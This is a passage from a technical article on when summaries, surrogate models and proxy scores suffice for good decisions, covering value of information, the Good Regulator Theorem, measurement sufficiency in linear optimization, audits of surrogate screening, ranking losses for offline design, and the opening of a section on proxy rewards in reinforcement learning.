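Let R be the reachable set, Z all the evidence and T a summary computed from Z. With all the evidence, the best rule picks the option whose expected value given Z is highest. With the summary, it picks the option whose expected value given T is highest. On average the two rules earn

W(Z) = E[ max E(v(x) | Z) ] and W(T) = E[ max E(v(x) | T) ],

where each maximum is over the options x in R. The summary is decision-sufficient for R if W(T) = W(Z). Otherwise it loses W(Z) − W(T), which is never negative. The value of information of Z is W(Z) minus what the chooser would earn by picking the best option on prior expectations alone. It is never negative either, because the chooser can always ignore the evidence.

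Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, use this definition and give a simple test for whether the loss is zero. They group together all the evidence that leads to the same summary. The loss is zero exactly when every group has an option that is best under every piece of evidence in that group.

Checking pieces of evidence in pairs is not enough to show that all the evidence with the same summary shares a best option. Suppose three pieces of evidence lead to the same summary. Options A and B are best under the first, B and C under the second, and A and C under the third. Any two pieces share a best option, but the three together do not. With m options, it is enough to check groups of up to m pieces. If no option is best throughout a group, one can choose for each option a piece of evidence under which it is not best,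 and these m or fewer pieces have no best option in common. Adding options can therefore create conflicts that appear only in larger groups.

Li and Shen measured the loss for a controller that decides whether a language model should help with a request, ask for clarification or refuse. The controller's inputs were the policy in force and two on/off features of the model's internal activity. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes such activity using a few active features at a time. Two people rated the responses, and the researchers converted the ratings to losses from 0 to 1. On 96 cases from policy areas not used in the fitting, the average loss of the best rule using the two features was 0.117 higher than that of the best rule with full information. With a second autoencoder, the gap was 0.108. On an earlier sample of 80 cases, which included areas used in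 the fitting, the gap was about 0.035 with either autoencoder.

In one pair of cases, the policy and both features were identical. One request was harmless, and helping had a loss of 0. The other asked for fabricated documents, and refusing had a loss of 0.1. A controller with full information would have an average loss of 0.05, but one without the information to distinguish the requests does best by refusing both, with an average loss of 0.3125. Better training cannot reduce this loss because it does not add the missing information.

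The measured losses are probably somewhat too high. The rule with full information picks the best-rated response in each case separately, so the optimizer's curse inflates its measured performance.

### Conditioning on scores and maximizing them

The best rule for a set of scores converts them to expected true values and then picks the option with the highest value, whereas maximizing picks the option with the highest raw score. Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse works similarly.

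Suppose the true values of two options are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Option A's score is exact, but option B's score includes an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. B's score has a variance of 10, of which 1 comes from its true value, so B's expected true value given its score is a tenth of that score. If A scores 1 and B scores 2, choosing the highest score selects B, although B is worth only 0.2 on average and A is certainly worth 1.

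| Rule | Expected true value of the choice |
|---|---|
| Pick the better option, knowing both true values | 0.56 |
| Pick the highest expected value given the scores | 0.42 |
| Pick the highest score | 0.24 |

Missing information in the scores accounts for a loss of 0.15, and choosing the highest score loses another 0.18. A more accurate score for B would reduce the first loss, and dividing B's score by ten before choosing would eliminate the second. Li and Shen similarly separate losses into parts due to missing information, restrictions on the rules the controller may use, and imperfect fitting.

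Top agreement in every state is enough to make a surrogate decision-sufficient, but it is not necessary. For example, if a surrogate scores each option at its true value multiplied by −1, the highest-scoring option is the worst one. But the true values can be recovered from the scores, so someone who knew the sign was reversed could choose the best option by picking the lowest score.

Conditioning therefore requires less of the surrogate than maximizing the score does, but the chooser needs to know how scores and true values vary together. A chooser who is wrong about this relationship can do worse by conditioning than by maximizing the score. The two rules agree if each score is the option's expected true value given all the evidence. If the chooser cares only about expected value, such scores are decision-sufficient for the options they cover, even when they are far from the true values.

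### Two bits and four options

Adding options can make a sufficient summary insufficient, and adding more can make it sufficient again. Let a and b be independent bits, each 0 or 1 with probability one half. The full evidence is both bits, and the summary contains only a.

- Option 1 pays 1 if a = 1 and otherwise 0.
- Option 2 always pays 0.5.
- Option 3 pays 2 if b = 1 and otherwise 0.
- Option 4 always pays 3.

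| Options available | No evidence | Summary (a) | Both bits | Loss from the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.375 | 0.375 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

With options 1 and 2, the best rule takes option 1 when a = 1 and option 2 otherwise, which earns 0.75 on average. Bit b affects neither option, so leaving it out doesn't lower this average.

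Option 3 is worth 1 on average to someone who doesn't know b. Neither of the other options can yield more, so a chooser with only the summary can do no better than always take option 3. A chooser who sees both bits takes option 3 when b = 1 and gets 2. When b = 0, this chooser chooses between the first two options and gets 0.75 on average. The overall average is (2 + 0.75)/2 = 1.375, so having only the summary lowers the average by 0.375.

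Option 4 beats everything else whatever the bits are. No evidence can change the choice, and the loss returns to zero.

Adding options can also raise or lower the value of information. Both bits together are worth 0.25 with two options, 0.375 with three and nothing with four. Bit a alone is worth 0.25 with two options but nothing with three. With three options, a is still worth 0.125 to someone who already knows b, because it shows which option to choose when b = 0. The value of evidence therefore depends on the other evidence the chooser has, as well as on the options.

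The summary is insufficient in Blackwell's sense even without option 3, because one cannot reconstruct b from a. By Blackwell's theorem, this must matter in some decision problem, and adding option 3 creates one. It would not affect a chooser limited to options 1 and 2.

Sufficiency for every subset of the options, by contrast, can only become harder to achieve as the set grows. The summary is sufficient for all four options together, but it loses value on some subsets, though only on {1, 3}, {2, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. All three lack option 4, so the chooser needs b if option 4 might become unavailable.

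A summary is sufficient for every subset of options if it is sufficient for every pair. If a summary loses nothing on any pair, then for each value of the summary, one option in each pair is at least as good as the other under all the evidence that leads to that value. These comparisons put the options in a fixed order, and the first option of any subset in that order is the best one under all that evidence. This result is the counterpart, for uncertain values, of the link between order agreement and subsets. In the example, the summary must reveal a to be sufficient for options 1 and 2, and b to be sufficient for options 2 and 3. A summary that is sufficient for every subset of the first three options must therefore contain all the evidence.

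### When the later problem is unknown

A chooser often has to decide what to record before knowing which options will be available, and so may need to keep much more than any single decision requires. An argument for this grew out of the Good Regulator Theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970 in "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". A regulator here is anything that acts on a system to keep some result under control, as a thermostat does with temperature.

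Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that the original proof proves much less than its title claims. Conant and Ashby prove that if a regulator is optimal and has no unnecessary randomness, its output is a function of the system's state. By that standard, a device that copies its input to its output counts as a model. The proof also assumes that the regulator observes the state perfectly. Without that assumption, the output of the simplest optimal regulator is a function of the posterior, but the regulator doesn't need to compute or store the posterior. If a hundred posteriors have the same optimal action, the regulator only has to produce that action.

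Wentworth changes the set-up so that information arrives in two rounds. The regulator sees some data, keeps a summary of them and discards the rest. It then learns which decision problem, or "game", it faces and acts on the summary. The summary must be as small as possible while still allowing optimal play in every game that might come up.

The proof assumes, for simplicity, that each game has a unique optimal strategy. If two sets of data give the same posterior, the same strategy is optimal for both in every game, so the smallest summary does not distinguish them. If they give different posteriors, and the optimal strategy differs between the two in at least one possible game, the summary must distinguish them or the regulator will sometimes play badly. If the family of games contains such a game for every pair of different posteriors, the summary distinguishes exactly what the posterior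 distinguishes, so it is the posterior itself, up to a change of labels.

How much a summary must record depends on the family of games the chooser might face. Suppose the data put the chance of rain at either 60% or 70%, and the chooser must later decide whether to buy a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. If the ticket always costs 0.50, the chooser should buy it in both cases, so a summary that merges the two cases loses nothing. If the price might be 0.65, the chooser should buy at 70% but not at 60%, so the summary has to distinguish them. If the ticket could have any price, the summary has to record the exact probability.

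Under the theorem, a surrogate may therefore need to contain a little or a lot, depending on how many games are possible. The richness condition nearly assumes the conclusion, because it requires a game for every distinction the summary is supposed to preserve. The theorem also applies only to perfect play and the smallest possible summary, which real systems don't have.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, removes the need for perfect play. The argument turns predictions into two-sided bets. If the better side of a bet wins with probability ½ + m, an agent that backs the worse side with probability w loses a fraction

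δ = w × 4m/(1 + 2m)

of the best achievable chance of success. An agent that loses only 5% on a bet with odds of 75 to 25 must therefore back the better side at least 92.5% of the time. On a 51 to 49 bet, always backing the worse side costs only about 4%, so good performance there proves almost nothing.

Nayebi recovers a whole model of an environment from an agent's bets on how often an action will have a given effect in n attempts. For every k from 0 to n, the agent must bet on either "at most k times" or "more than k times". The k at which it switches sides shows roughly how likely it thinks the effect is. If the agent performs well on average over these bets, the true probabilities can be estimated from its choices to within an error that shrinks as n grows and as performance improves. For agents that see only part of their environment, a related result limits how often an agent can have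 the same memory state in situations that call for clearly different bets.

As Nayebi emphasizes, none of this means an agent must keep distinctions that its tasks never test. The same principle underlies value equivalence, which requires a planning model to be accurate only about the values the planner needs.

### Which measurements settle a linear problem

Many practical choices, such as picking a route through a city, have too many options to score each one separately. A route's travel time is the sum of the times for its sections, so measuring a few sections gives information about many routes at once. In *Data Informativeness in Linear Optimization under Uncertainty*, Bennouna, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) work out exactly which measurements are enough to find the best option.

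In this setting, an option is a list of quantities x, and its cost c·x is the sum of each quantity times its unit cost. The chooser knows which options are feasible, but knows only that the list of unit costs c lies in some set C. A measurement q reveals the exact value of q·c. The chooser must pick all the measurements in advance, as a city would if each field study for a new subway line took months. The data are sufficient if they determine the cheapest options for every possible c in C.

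Call an option a possible winner if it is cheapest for at least one cost list in C. For a set C that is convex and contains none of its boundary, the theorem is as follows:

The data are sufficient if and only if every difference between two options that could be optimal is a combination of the measured directions and directions in which prior knowledge fixes the cost.

Suppose every route from home to work crosses the same bridge and then follows one of three roads. The bridge costs between 1 and 9, the north and middle roads each cost between 4 and 6, and the south road costs between 10 and 12. Only the north and middle routes can be cheapest. Both include the bridge, so the difference between their total costs is the cost of the north road minus that of the middle road. One measurement of that difference is enough to choose between them. If the chooser can only measure roads one at a time,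 they need to measure the north and middle roads, but not the bridge or the south road.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose the chooser measures only the bridge and the north road, and the north road costs 5. The middle road might cost 4.9 or 5.1. Both costs fit the data but lead to different choices. In general, if two options can each be the best choice, some costs in between make them tie. If the data leave out a needed difference, costs can move slightly to either side of a tie without changing any measurement.

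Once the data are sufficient, the chooser can take any cost list in C that fits them and pick the option that is cheapest under that list. The list serves as a surrogate, and it can be badly wrong about values. Suppose the bridge really costs 8, the north road 5.5 and the middle road 4.5. The measured difference is 1, and costs of 2, 5.9 and 4.9 would give the same difference. These figures put each of the two routes 5.6 below its real cost, but the middle road is still the best choice.

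The set of options matters here, as it did with the two bits. If the south road might cost as little as 5, it could be the cheapest, and the chooser needs either two independent comparisons or measurements of all three roads. If a new tunnel can replace the roads for a cost between 1 and 2, it is always the cheapest, and the chooser needs no data. Prior knowledge matters too. If the north road is known to cost exactly 5, measuring the middle road is enough to choose between the two.

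Bennouna and colleagues prove that if prior knowledge places no limits on costs, so that C is a whole linear space, then any rule based on insufficient data can do arbitrarily worse than the cheapest option for some costs. They also prove that, under mild conditions, data that always reveal one cheapest option reveal all of them, so seeking only one does not reduce the measurements needed. Besides planning subway lines, they apply the theory to choosing which job candidates to interview.

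### Finding and checking sufficient data

The routes that might be best are easy to see in the three-road example, but they can be very hard to identify in large problems. Bennouna and colleagues find the needed directions one at a time by searching for an option that might be best and that the directions found so far do not account for. Each step requires solving an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, which can take a very long time. Even when the directions are known, picking the fewest measurements from a restricted list is NP-hard in general, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. For some well-structured lists, Bennouna and colleagues give fast algorithms that need at most one measurement more than the minimum.

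Ye, Amin and Özdağlar (2026) show in *Learning Decision-Sufficient Representations for Linear Optimization* that even counting the needed directions is NP-hard. Their proof translates logic puzzles into road networks. An uncertain budget can lengthen some of the roads, and a particular road can become part of a shortest route only if the puzzle has a solution. Finding out whether a road could be on a shortest route is therefore as hard as solving the puzzle.

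Checking whether a given set of measurements is sufficient is also hard. A single pair of cost lists that give the same data but different winners proves the measurements insufficient, but proving sufficiency requires ruling out every such pair. Ye and colleagues prove that this check is coNP-hard, so again there is no fast general method unless P = NP. The check remains coNP-hard when the data set is empty, so it can be hard to tell even whether the chooser already knows enough without measuring anything.

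The difficulty also arises outside linear problems. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, asks when one can remove an input, such as a sensor, without changing the best actions in any admitted situation. Given a complete table of situations and their best actions, one can check this by comparing rows. If a compact circuit computes the values instead, checking whether a single input can be removed is coNP-complete, even with two actions. If some combinations of inputs cannot occur, there may be several minimal sets of inputs to keep. Finding one within a given limit then belongs to a class believed to be harder still, because one must choose a set and show that no pair of situations is a counterexample.

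Simas also shows how much a test sample can miss. A program for recognizing handwritten digits read each image as 16 blocks, each with four possible values. On 510 test images, 11 of the blocks were enough to reproduce all its answers. Over all 4¹⁶ combinations, about 4.3 billion, 15 were needed. For each of the four extra blocks, there were two inputs that matched in the 11 blocks but differed in that block and received different answers. The full check was feasible only because the program was a decision tree, whose branches divide the inputs into regions with a single answer each. Most of the 4.3 billion combinations don't look like digits, so whether the four extra blocks matter depends on which inputs the program will receive.

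Ye and colleagues make the problem tractable by weakening the requirement. They call data sufficient at a particular list of costs if every other list that fits the data shares a best option with it. Suppose the north road costs between 4 and 6 and the middle road between 5 and 7. If the north road costs 4.5, it must be the cheaper one, so measuring it alone is sufficient. If it costs 5.5, the chooser also needs to know about the middle road.

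For a known cost list, such as one from a past problem, their algorithm finds sufficient measurements in polynomial time under a standard technical condition. It starts with the best option for that list and looks for another list that fits the measurements so far but under which a different option is better. If it finds one, it moves from the known list toward the new one until another option first ties with the original best, then adds a measurement of the difference between the two. It stops when no such list remains, after at most d* measurements, where d* is the number of needed directions in the whole problem.

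The algorithm can then go through n past cost lists and add measurements only when the existing ones fail. Ye and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the final set's chance of failing on a new list is at most about d*/n, up to logarithmic factors. With 10 needed directions and 10,000 past lists, that is on the order of 0.1%. The bound does not depend on the number of unit costs, so a city with a million road sections needs no more past examples than a small town with the same d*. The guarantee assumes that new costs come from the same distribution as the old ones, and the measurements can still fail on rare cost lists.

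## Screening candidate designs with a predictive model

In screening, a model scores many candidate designs with little computation, and only the designs it selects get an expensive true test, such as synthesizing a molecule or training a neural network. The model is the surrogate, each design is an option, and an option's true value is the result its test would give. Researchers usually judge the model by its average accuracy on designs they have already tested.

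Ma and Zhao examined this practice on three tasks where they knew the true value of every option. In the first, the options are 1,152 configurations of gradient boosting, a learning method that combines many small decision trees. An option's true value is its performance on data about diabetes patients. In the second, the options are 576 configurations of a support-vector machine, another learning method, and their true values come from data on breast cancer. The third uses NAS-Bench-201, a public record of the accuracy that 15,625 image-recognition network designs reached after training.

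Each surrogate was trained on a small sample of these results, with 40 to 160 options for the first two tasks and 100 to 400 for the third. The surrogates came from six families: random forests, extremely randomized trees, gradient boosting, nearest neighbors, ridge regression (a linear formula) and a pessimistic form of gradient boosting designed to score 80% of options below their true value. Some training samples were representative. Others came only from the worse half of the options, as happens when nobody has found the good designs yet. Each simulated search then drew between 3 and 1,000 options at random (N) and selected the one with the highest score.

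An option is inflated if its score exceeds its true value by more than a set tolerance. Ma and Zhao set the tolerance at 5% of the range of true values in the first two tasks and 2 percentage points of accuracy in the third. They count a search as a failure if it selects an inflated option. This measures disappointment rather than regret, so a search can fail even if it selects the best option.

### Why average accuracy fails as a test

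R² equals 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared errors to the sum of squared deviations of the true values from their mean. Both sums cover every option, so an error of fixed size on one option affects R² less as the number of options grows.

Ma and Zhao's proof uses N options, half of them worth 1 and half worth 0. The surrogate is exact except for one worthless option, which it scores at, say, 1.1. The squared deviations of the true values from their mean add up to N/4 and the only squared error is 1.21, so R² is 1 − 4.84/N, or 0.995 for 1,000 options and 0.99995 for 100,000. The selected option is still worthless every time, because selection depends only on the top-scoring option, which is just one of the N options that count equally toward R².

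The number of inflated options can be just as misleading, although it looks more relevant. On the support-vector task, two ridge models built by the same recipe inflated 24.7% and 25.2% of random options. In searches over 1,000 options, the selected option was inflated in 0% of searches with the first model and 100% with the second.

Such a split is possible because the search is wide. A search that draws 1,000 times from 576 options, with repeats allowed, includes at least one of the three options the surrogate ranks highest 99.5% of the time. The failure rate at that width therefore mainly reflects about three options, and a count over all 576 is weak evidence about them.

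The split recurred among ten ridge models trained on representative data for the gradient-boosting task. All ten inflated between 28% and 33% of random options, but at N = 1,000, four failed in more than 97% of searches, five in fewer than 1%, and one in 13%. On the network task, ridge models failed in 95% of searches at N = 100 and in all of them at N = 1,000, even with representative data.

### Models that get safer as the search widens

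On the gradient-boosting task, the failure rate of two other model families, random forests and nearest-neighbor models, fell toward zero as the search widened, averaging at most 0.1% at N = 1,000 with either kind of training data. These models inflated up to 33% of random options, about as many as the ridge models did. Wide searches therefore reached many inflated options, but they almost never selected one because those options did not have the top scores.

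A likely reason is that these models score an option by averaging the true values of similar options in the training sample, so an option gets a top score only if it resembles several that had high true values. A ridge model instead extends a linear trend beyond the training sample, so it can score an unfamiliar option above the true value of every option in that sample.

Ma and Zhao's data fit this explanation. Of 60 ridge models on the gradient-boosting task, 20 failed in most searches at N = 1,000. In 99.6% of pairs of one failing and one sound ridge model, the failing model's top score rose further above the best training result. Checking for this warning sign requires no extra tests, but neither it nor three other signs worked for gradient-boosting surrogates. Only 7 of those 60 surrogates failed, so the evidence for them is weak.

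The good record of the averaging models is also partly due to how failure is defined. A random forest trained only on the worse half of the options cannot score anything above the median, so it cannot overestimate any option from the better half. It can avoid failure by selecting a middling option that it scores accurately, even though its regret may be large.

### Auditing the selected option

An audit of the selected option copies the planned search. The auditor draws N options from the source the search will use, scores them with the surrogate, and runs a true test on only the top-scoring one. The auditor records whether that option's score was inflated, then repeats the process with N new options. Each round requires one true test, however large N is.

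If the failure rate were 1% or more, 300 rounds in a row without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. So 300 clean rounds show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

An auditor who tests random options instead learns what share of all options is inflated, but not whether those options get the top scores. To be safe, the auditor must assume they do. Keeping the failure rate below 1% at N = 100 then requires that no more than about one option in 10,000 is inflated, and showing this takes around 30,000 clean tests. Ma and Zhao prove that this gap holds in general, with random testing requiring about N times as many tests.

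Testing random options can also lead the auditor to reject a good surrogate. One pessimistic model on the gradient-boosting task inflated 4.8% of random options, far above one in 10,000, but the simulated searches that used it at N = 100 never selected an inflated option.

A similar audit sets a floor for the true value of future selections. In Ma and Zhao's version, the auditor runs 120 searches of 100 options each, tests the 120 selected options and takes the 12th-lowest result as the floor. With 95% confidence, at most 20% of future selections will fall below it. The guarantee holds for any surrogate, because a bad one gets a low floor.

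They compared this floor with a standard alternative, which measures how far the scores of 120 random options exceed their true values and then subtracts a margin large enough to cover 80% of those gaps. Across 16 combinations of task, model and training data, the margin was too small for 12% to 23% of new random options, close to the intended 20%, but for selected options it was too small in up to 99% of cases. The floor from tested winners failed at most 15% of the time in any combination.

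### The higher price of ruling out regret

A selected option can pass these audits even if the search missed a much better one. To bound the regret, the auditor also needs to test one fresh random option in each round and count how often it is truly better than the winner by more than the tolerance.

Let q be the chance of that happening in one round. If a search's regret exceeds the tolerance, some option in it is better than the winner by more than the tolerance. Removing that option would not change the winner, so it is in the same position as a fresh draw compared with the winner of the other N − 1. Any of the N options could be that option, so the chance of such a regret is at most N × q.

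The factor of N means that the guarantee requires many true tests. Keeping the chance of excessive regret below 10% at N = 100 requires showing that q is below 0.1%. That takes about 3,000 clean rounds, or 5,990 true tests, compared with about 250 tests for a guarantee about only the winner's own value.

Ma and Zhao prove that the number of tests any audit needs must grow in proportion to N divided by the permitted failure rate. Suppose the surrogate gives low scores to half of all options, and these fall into many small groups that look alike. Either every option is worthless, so no choice causes regret, or one unknown group is valuable but is passed over because of its low scores. An auditor can distinguish the two cases only by testing an option from the right group, and the scores don't show which group that is. For the example above, however, the proven minimum is only about 112 tests,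 so an audit that needs far fewer tests than theirs may exist.

Ma and Zhao also warn that a perfect surrogate can fail to qualify for their certificate. If the scores equal the true values and no two options tie, a fresh option beats the best of 99 others once in 100 rounds, because it is sometimes the best of the 100. With a tolerance of zero, the bound on the chance of regret is therefore 100 × 1%, or 100%, although the regret is always zero. In a simulated task with several nearly equal peaks, the bound stayed near 73% even for perfect scores. Failing to qualify does not show that the surrogate is bad, or that a better one would pass. Counting only fresh options that score below the winner would tighten the bound. When every true value is known, Ma and Zhao recommend also reporting the directly measured failure rate. On the tasks they examined, this rate was several times lower than the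 bound.

### How well each diagnostic tracked regret

To compare diagnostics, Ma and Zhao trained 72 surrogates for each task and each kind of training data, 432 in all. They ranked the surrogates by their regret in searches over 100 options. The table shows how strongly that ranking correlated with the rankings by three diagnostics: the rate q from the audit with a fresh option, the share of random pairs that the surrogate inverts by more than the tolerance, and R².

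| Task | Training data | Selection audit | Inverted pairs | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | Representative | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Gradient boosting | Worse half | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Support-vector machine | Representative | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Support-vector machine | Worse half | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Image networks | Representative | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Image networks | Worse half | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

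R² worked fairly well on the gradient-boosting task and poorly on the networks, and R² alone does not show in advance whether it will work. All three diagnostics tracked regret less closely on the support-vector task than on the gradient-boosting task. Nearly a quarter of the support-vector configurations are within the tolerance of the best, so most choices there have little regret to predict.

The figures for the selection audit somewhat overstate how well it would perform in practice. Ma and Zhao used far more rounds than would be practical in a real audit, so many that the audit comes close to simulating the searches it is supposed to predict. With 120 rounds, the correlations were between 0.80 and 0.94, still higher than those for R² in every row.

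Even 120 rounds require 240 true tests, which is more than the surrogates for the first two tasks had for training and equals 42% of the 576 support-vector configurations. Someone choosing only among those configurations would probably do better to use the tests on the highest-scoring ones.

### Why a pass expires

A passing result applies only to the trained model, source of options and search width that were tested. Retraining can change which options get the top scores, even with the same recipe. On the support-vector task, two pessimistic models trained with the same recipe inflated 9.0% and 11.6% of random options. At N = 100, the first model performed well, but 30% of searches using the second selected an inflated option.

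The source of options can also drift. If the probability of drawing any given group of options changes by at most β, the failure rate of a search over N options rises by at most Nβ. At N = 100, a drift of 1% makes this bound useless. The floors held under more drift than that when Ma and Zhao mixed weak network designs into the source. The share of winners below the floor first exceeded the permitted 20% at a drift of about 20%, and it reached 27% at a drift of 39%. Weak designs rarely win a search over 100 options, so adding more of them changes few selections. Ma and Zhao did not test drift toward stronger designs, reasoning that it can only raise the winners' values.

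In practice nobody knows the size of the drift, so the paper recommends repeating the audit after any change. Repeating it restored a valid floor in all 48 cases with drifting sources. It also did so in all 24 cases where the true value itself changed from accuracy on one set of images to accuracy on another.

The new audit must use true tests. Suppose two options are worth 0 and 1, but the surrogate scores them 1 and 0. If a program records these scores as measurements, repeated entries for the same option always agree. The program's calculated confidence rises until it certifies the worthless option without running any true tests.

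Ma and Zhao therefore use predictions to choose what to test next but base every conclusion only on true tests. A bad surrogate can waste tests, but it cannot raise the certificate's stated risk of error. On the gradient-boosting task, a search guided by a surrogate with representative training data reached a target quality after 94 tests, compared with 204 for random testing. With a surrogate trained on the worse half, the search did worse than random testing for most of its 340-test budget. When Ma and Zhao relied on that surrogate without any tests, it predicted a value of 0.43 for an option whose true value was 0.34, and the regret was 38% of the range of true values.

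### What screening saves

Whether a surrogate reduces the number of true tests depends on the goal. Certifying the best option on a fixed list requires testing every option at least once if nothing is known about how their values are related, and predictions cannot replace any of those tests. When the tests are noisy, options with similar values must each be tested many times. On the gradient-boosting task, certifying that an option was within 5% of the range from the best took an average of 480,555 simulated noisy tests.

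Screening is useful when any sufficiently good option will do and generating new candidates takes negligible effort. Random testing needs 100 tests on average to find a network design in the top 1%. Ma and Zhao used a surrogate to score 100 designs at a time and tested only the highest-scoring one. About 25% of the designs they tested were in the top 1%, so finding one took about four tests, a 25-fold reduction. On the gradient-boosting task, screening reduced the number of tests 33-fold.

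These figures exclude the 200 tests used to train the surrogate and the 120 used to audit it. If those tests are counted, the saving on the network task depends on how many good designs the project needs.

| Good designs needed | Tests per good design | Saving over random testing |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 16.8 | 6-fold |
| 100 | 7.2 | 14-fold |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 23-fold |

Screening breaks even at about four designs. Random testing is also a weak baseline, as Ma and Zhao acknowledge, because methods that learn from each test could narrow the gap. The audit shows in advance whether the winners are likely to be good enough to justify the project. It doesn't add to the saving, because every winner gets its own true test anyway.

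A guarantee against regret requires many more tests. In a simulated task with 12,000 options, the approach that needed the fewest tests to provide one at N = 100 used 600 for training and 6,742 for the audit, together equal to 61% of the options. Choosing the training options at random worked better than choosing those with the highest predicted values, which required 1,800 training tests for the same guarantee. Training tests chosen by predicted value tended to cluster around lower peaks, so the surrogate learned little about better regions.

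Correcting a nearly perfect surrogate is different. Ma and Zhao started from exact scores and raised some of them. Raising up to 20% of the scores by no more than the tolerance did no harm. When they raised scores by twice the tolerance, the surrogate no longer passed. Testing the highest-scoring options and correcting their scores made it pass again after 50 to 530 tests, while correcting scores at random had not done so after 6,400.

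The guarantees also apply only to a single selection or to a choice among a fixed number of complete policies, not to a learner that builds each decision on earlier ones. The reductions in effort proved for screening concern only the value of the selected option. Whether a surrogate can reduce the effort needed to rule out regret when options share a known structure is still an open problem.

### Training a surrogate to rank

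In offline design, the surrogate must be trained on a fixed set of past results, and no candidate can be tested until the search ends. Surrogates are usually trained to minimize squared error, but Tan and colleagues instead used losses from web search and recommendation, where the aim is to order a list correctly. Their best one, ListNet, converts each true value v in a list into a probability proportional to e^v, does the same with the surrogate's scores, and penalizes the difference between the two sets of probabilities.

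Surrogates trained to rank designs were tested on five design tasks: two simulated robots, a superconducting material and two DNA sequences. Each method proposed 128 designs per task and was scored on the best one. Among 22 methods, the two ranking-trained surrogates had the best average ranks, 2.2 and 2.7. The next best method averaged 5.9.

Changing only the loss had a smaller effect. Tan and colleagues replaced squared error with ListNet in nine existing methods and tested each on the five tasks, giving 45 comparisons. The result improved in 37, stayed the same in 6 and got worse in 2. The median gain was 1.7%, and many gains were smaller than the variation between random seeds.

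Getting the order right is also not enough to minimize these losses. ListNet reaches its minimum only when the scores equal the true values plus a constant. The other main loss, RankCosine, measures the angle between the list of scores and the list of true values, so its minimum requires the scores to be a positive multiple of the true values. The experiments therefore show that these losses work well, but they don't show that training on order alone is enough.

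Tan and colleagues also argue that ranking losses resist extreme errors in the data, but their example does not support this. They fit straight lines to four points from a rising curve, one of which has a huge error. The least-squares line slopes down, while the line they trained with RankCosine slopes up. The loss itself cannot explain this difference, because a straight line minimizes RankCosine when its predictions make the smallest possible angle with the data. That line is the least-squares line or a positive multiple of it, so it slopes down too. Training took 1,000 small steps and probably stopped before reaching the minimum.

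Lyu and colleagues try to prove that ranking is the better training goal, but they do so by comparing upper bounds, and a lower upper bound does not imply a lower error. They compare their squared-error bound, which is uninformative when good and bad designs are close in value, with a bound on the rate of ranking errors after training with a ranking loss. The two bounds also rest on different assumptions. Only the ranking bound includes a penalty for the difference between the training designs and the near-best ones. The squared-error bound omits it because its proof treats half of the training designs as near-best, which is rarely true of offline data.

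Their own method focuses on the comparisons that matter most for choosing a design. It labels the top 20% of the training designs as good, then pairs a good design with one from the other 80% in 90% of its training pairs and uses two good designs in the rest. The loss for a pair is zero once the better design scores higher by a set margin. This method had the best average rank, 1.6, among seven methods compared on the same five tasks. The comparison included Tan and colleagues' RankCosine surrogate but not their ListNet one, whose published scores are higher on three of the five.

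*Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization* (2026) trains its surrogate with one term that matches average predictions to true values and another that penalizes misordered pairs, because the later search uses both the size of the predictions and their order.

### When the search leaves the training data

Offline search usually aims at designs better than any in the data, so it tends to move away from the data. Lyu and colleagues tested how this distance affects a surrogate's rankings, using a standard test function with two variables and three equally good peaks. They trained surrogates on the worst 60% of the designs and measured how often each surrogate ranked a near-best design below a worse one. The error rate rose with distance from the training data for all three training methods, although Lyu and colleagues' own method had the lowest rate throughout.

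They also derive an upper bound that grows with the average distance between the near-best designs and the training data, and they describe it as an intrinsic limit on offline design. An upper bound cannot show that errors must be large, but a simpler argument supports the conclusion better. If two designs are far from all the data, two sets of true values can fit the data equally well even though the first design is better under one set and the second is better under the other. No loss can make a surrogate right in both cases. The ranking must therefore rest on an assumption about how values continue beyond the data, and that assumption may be wrong.

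Tan and colleagues likewise report finding no theory of when a ranking loss orders unfamiliar designs better than squared error does. Their measure of overlap between a surrogate's top designs and the true top designs was less useful on some tasks, with correlations to the final result of 0.26 for an ant-like robot, 0.10 for the superconductor and −0.09 for the longer DNA sequence.

Continued testing can reveal a surrogate's errors in places that only the search visits. In Bayesian optimization, the search alternates between updating the surrogate and running true tests on promising options. If the surrogate overrates an option and the search selects it, the true test reveals the error, and the next round of training can correct it. *OPBO* (Peng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural network trained to predict the order of options as the surrogate, and picks the ten highest-ranked candidates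 in each round instead of only the best. On problems with more than 500 variables, this outperformed both a network trained to predict values and the usual surrogate, a Gaussian process.

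## Proxy rewards and world models compared over sets of policies

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Its options are policies, each of which gives the probability of every action in every state. These probabilities can take any value from 0 to 1, so there are infinitely many policies, and training can move through them in very small steps. A policy's true value depends on the true reward, which scores each action by what the designer wants. Designers can rarely write that reward down, so they train the program on a proxy reward instead. The surrogate is the policy's value under the proxy.

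### Reward and visit counts

The value of a policy is the total reward it earns on average, with later rewards counting for less. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γ^t of its size, where γ, the discount factor, is below 1. The visit count F(s, a) is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, discounted in the same way. If R(s, a) is the reward for that action in that state, the policy's value is

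J = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a), summing over all states and actions.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and a robot charges its battery on the first step and cleans on every step after that. Its visit counts are 1 for charging and 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 for cleaning. If charging earns 0 and cleaning earns 2, the policy is worth 18.

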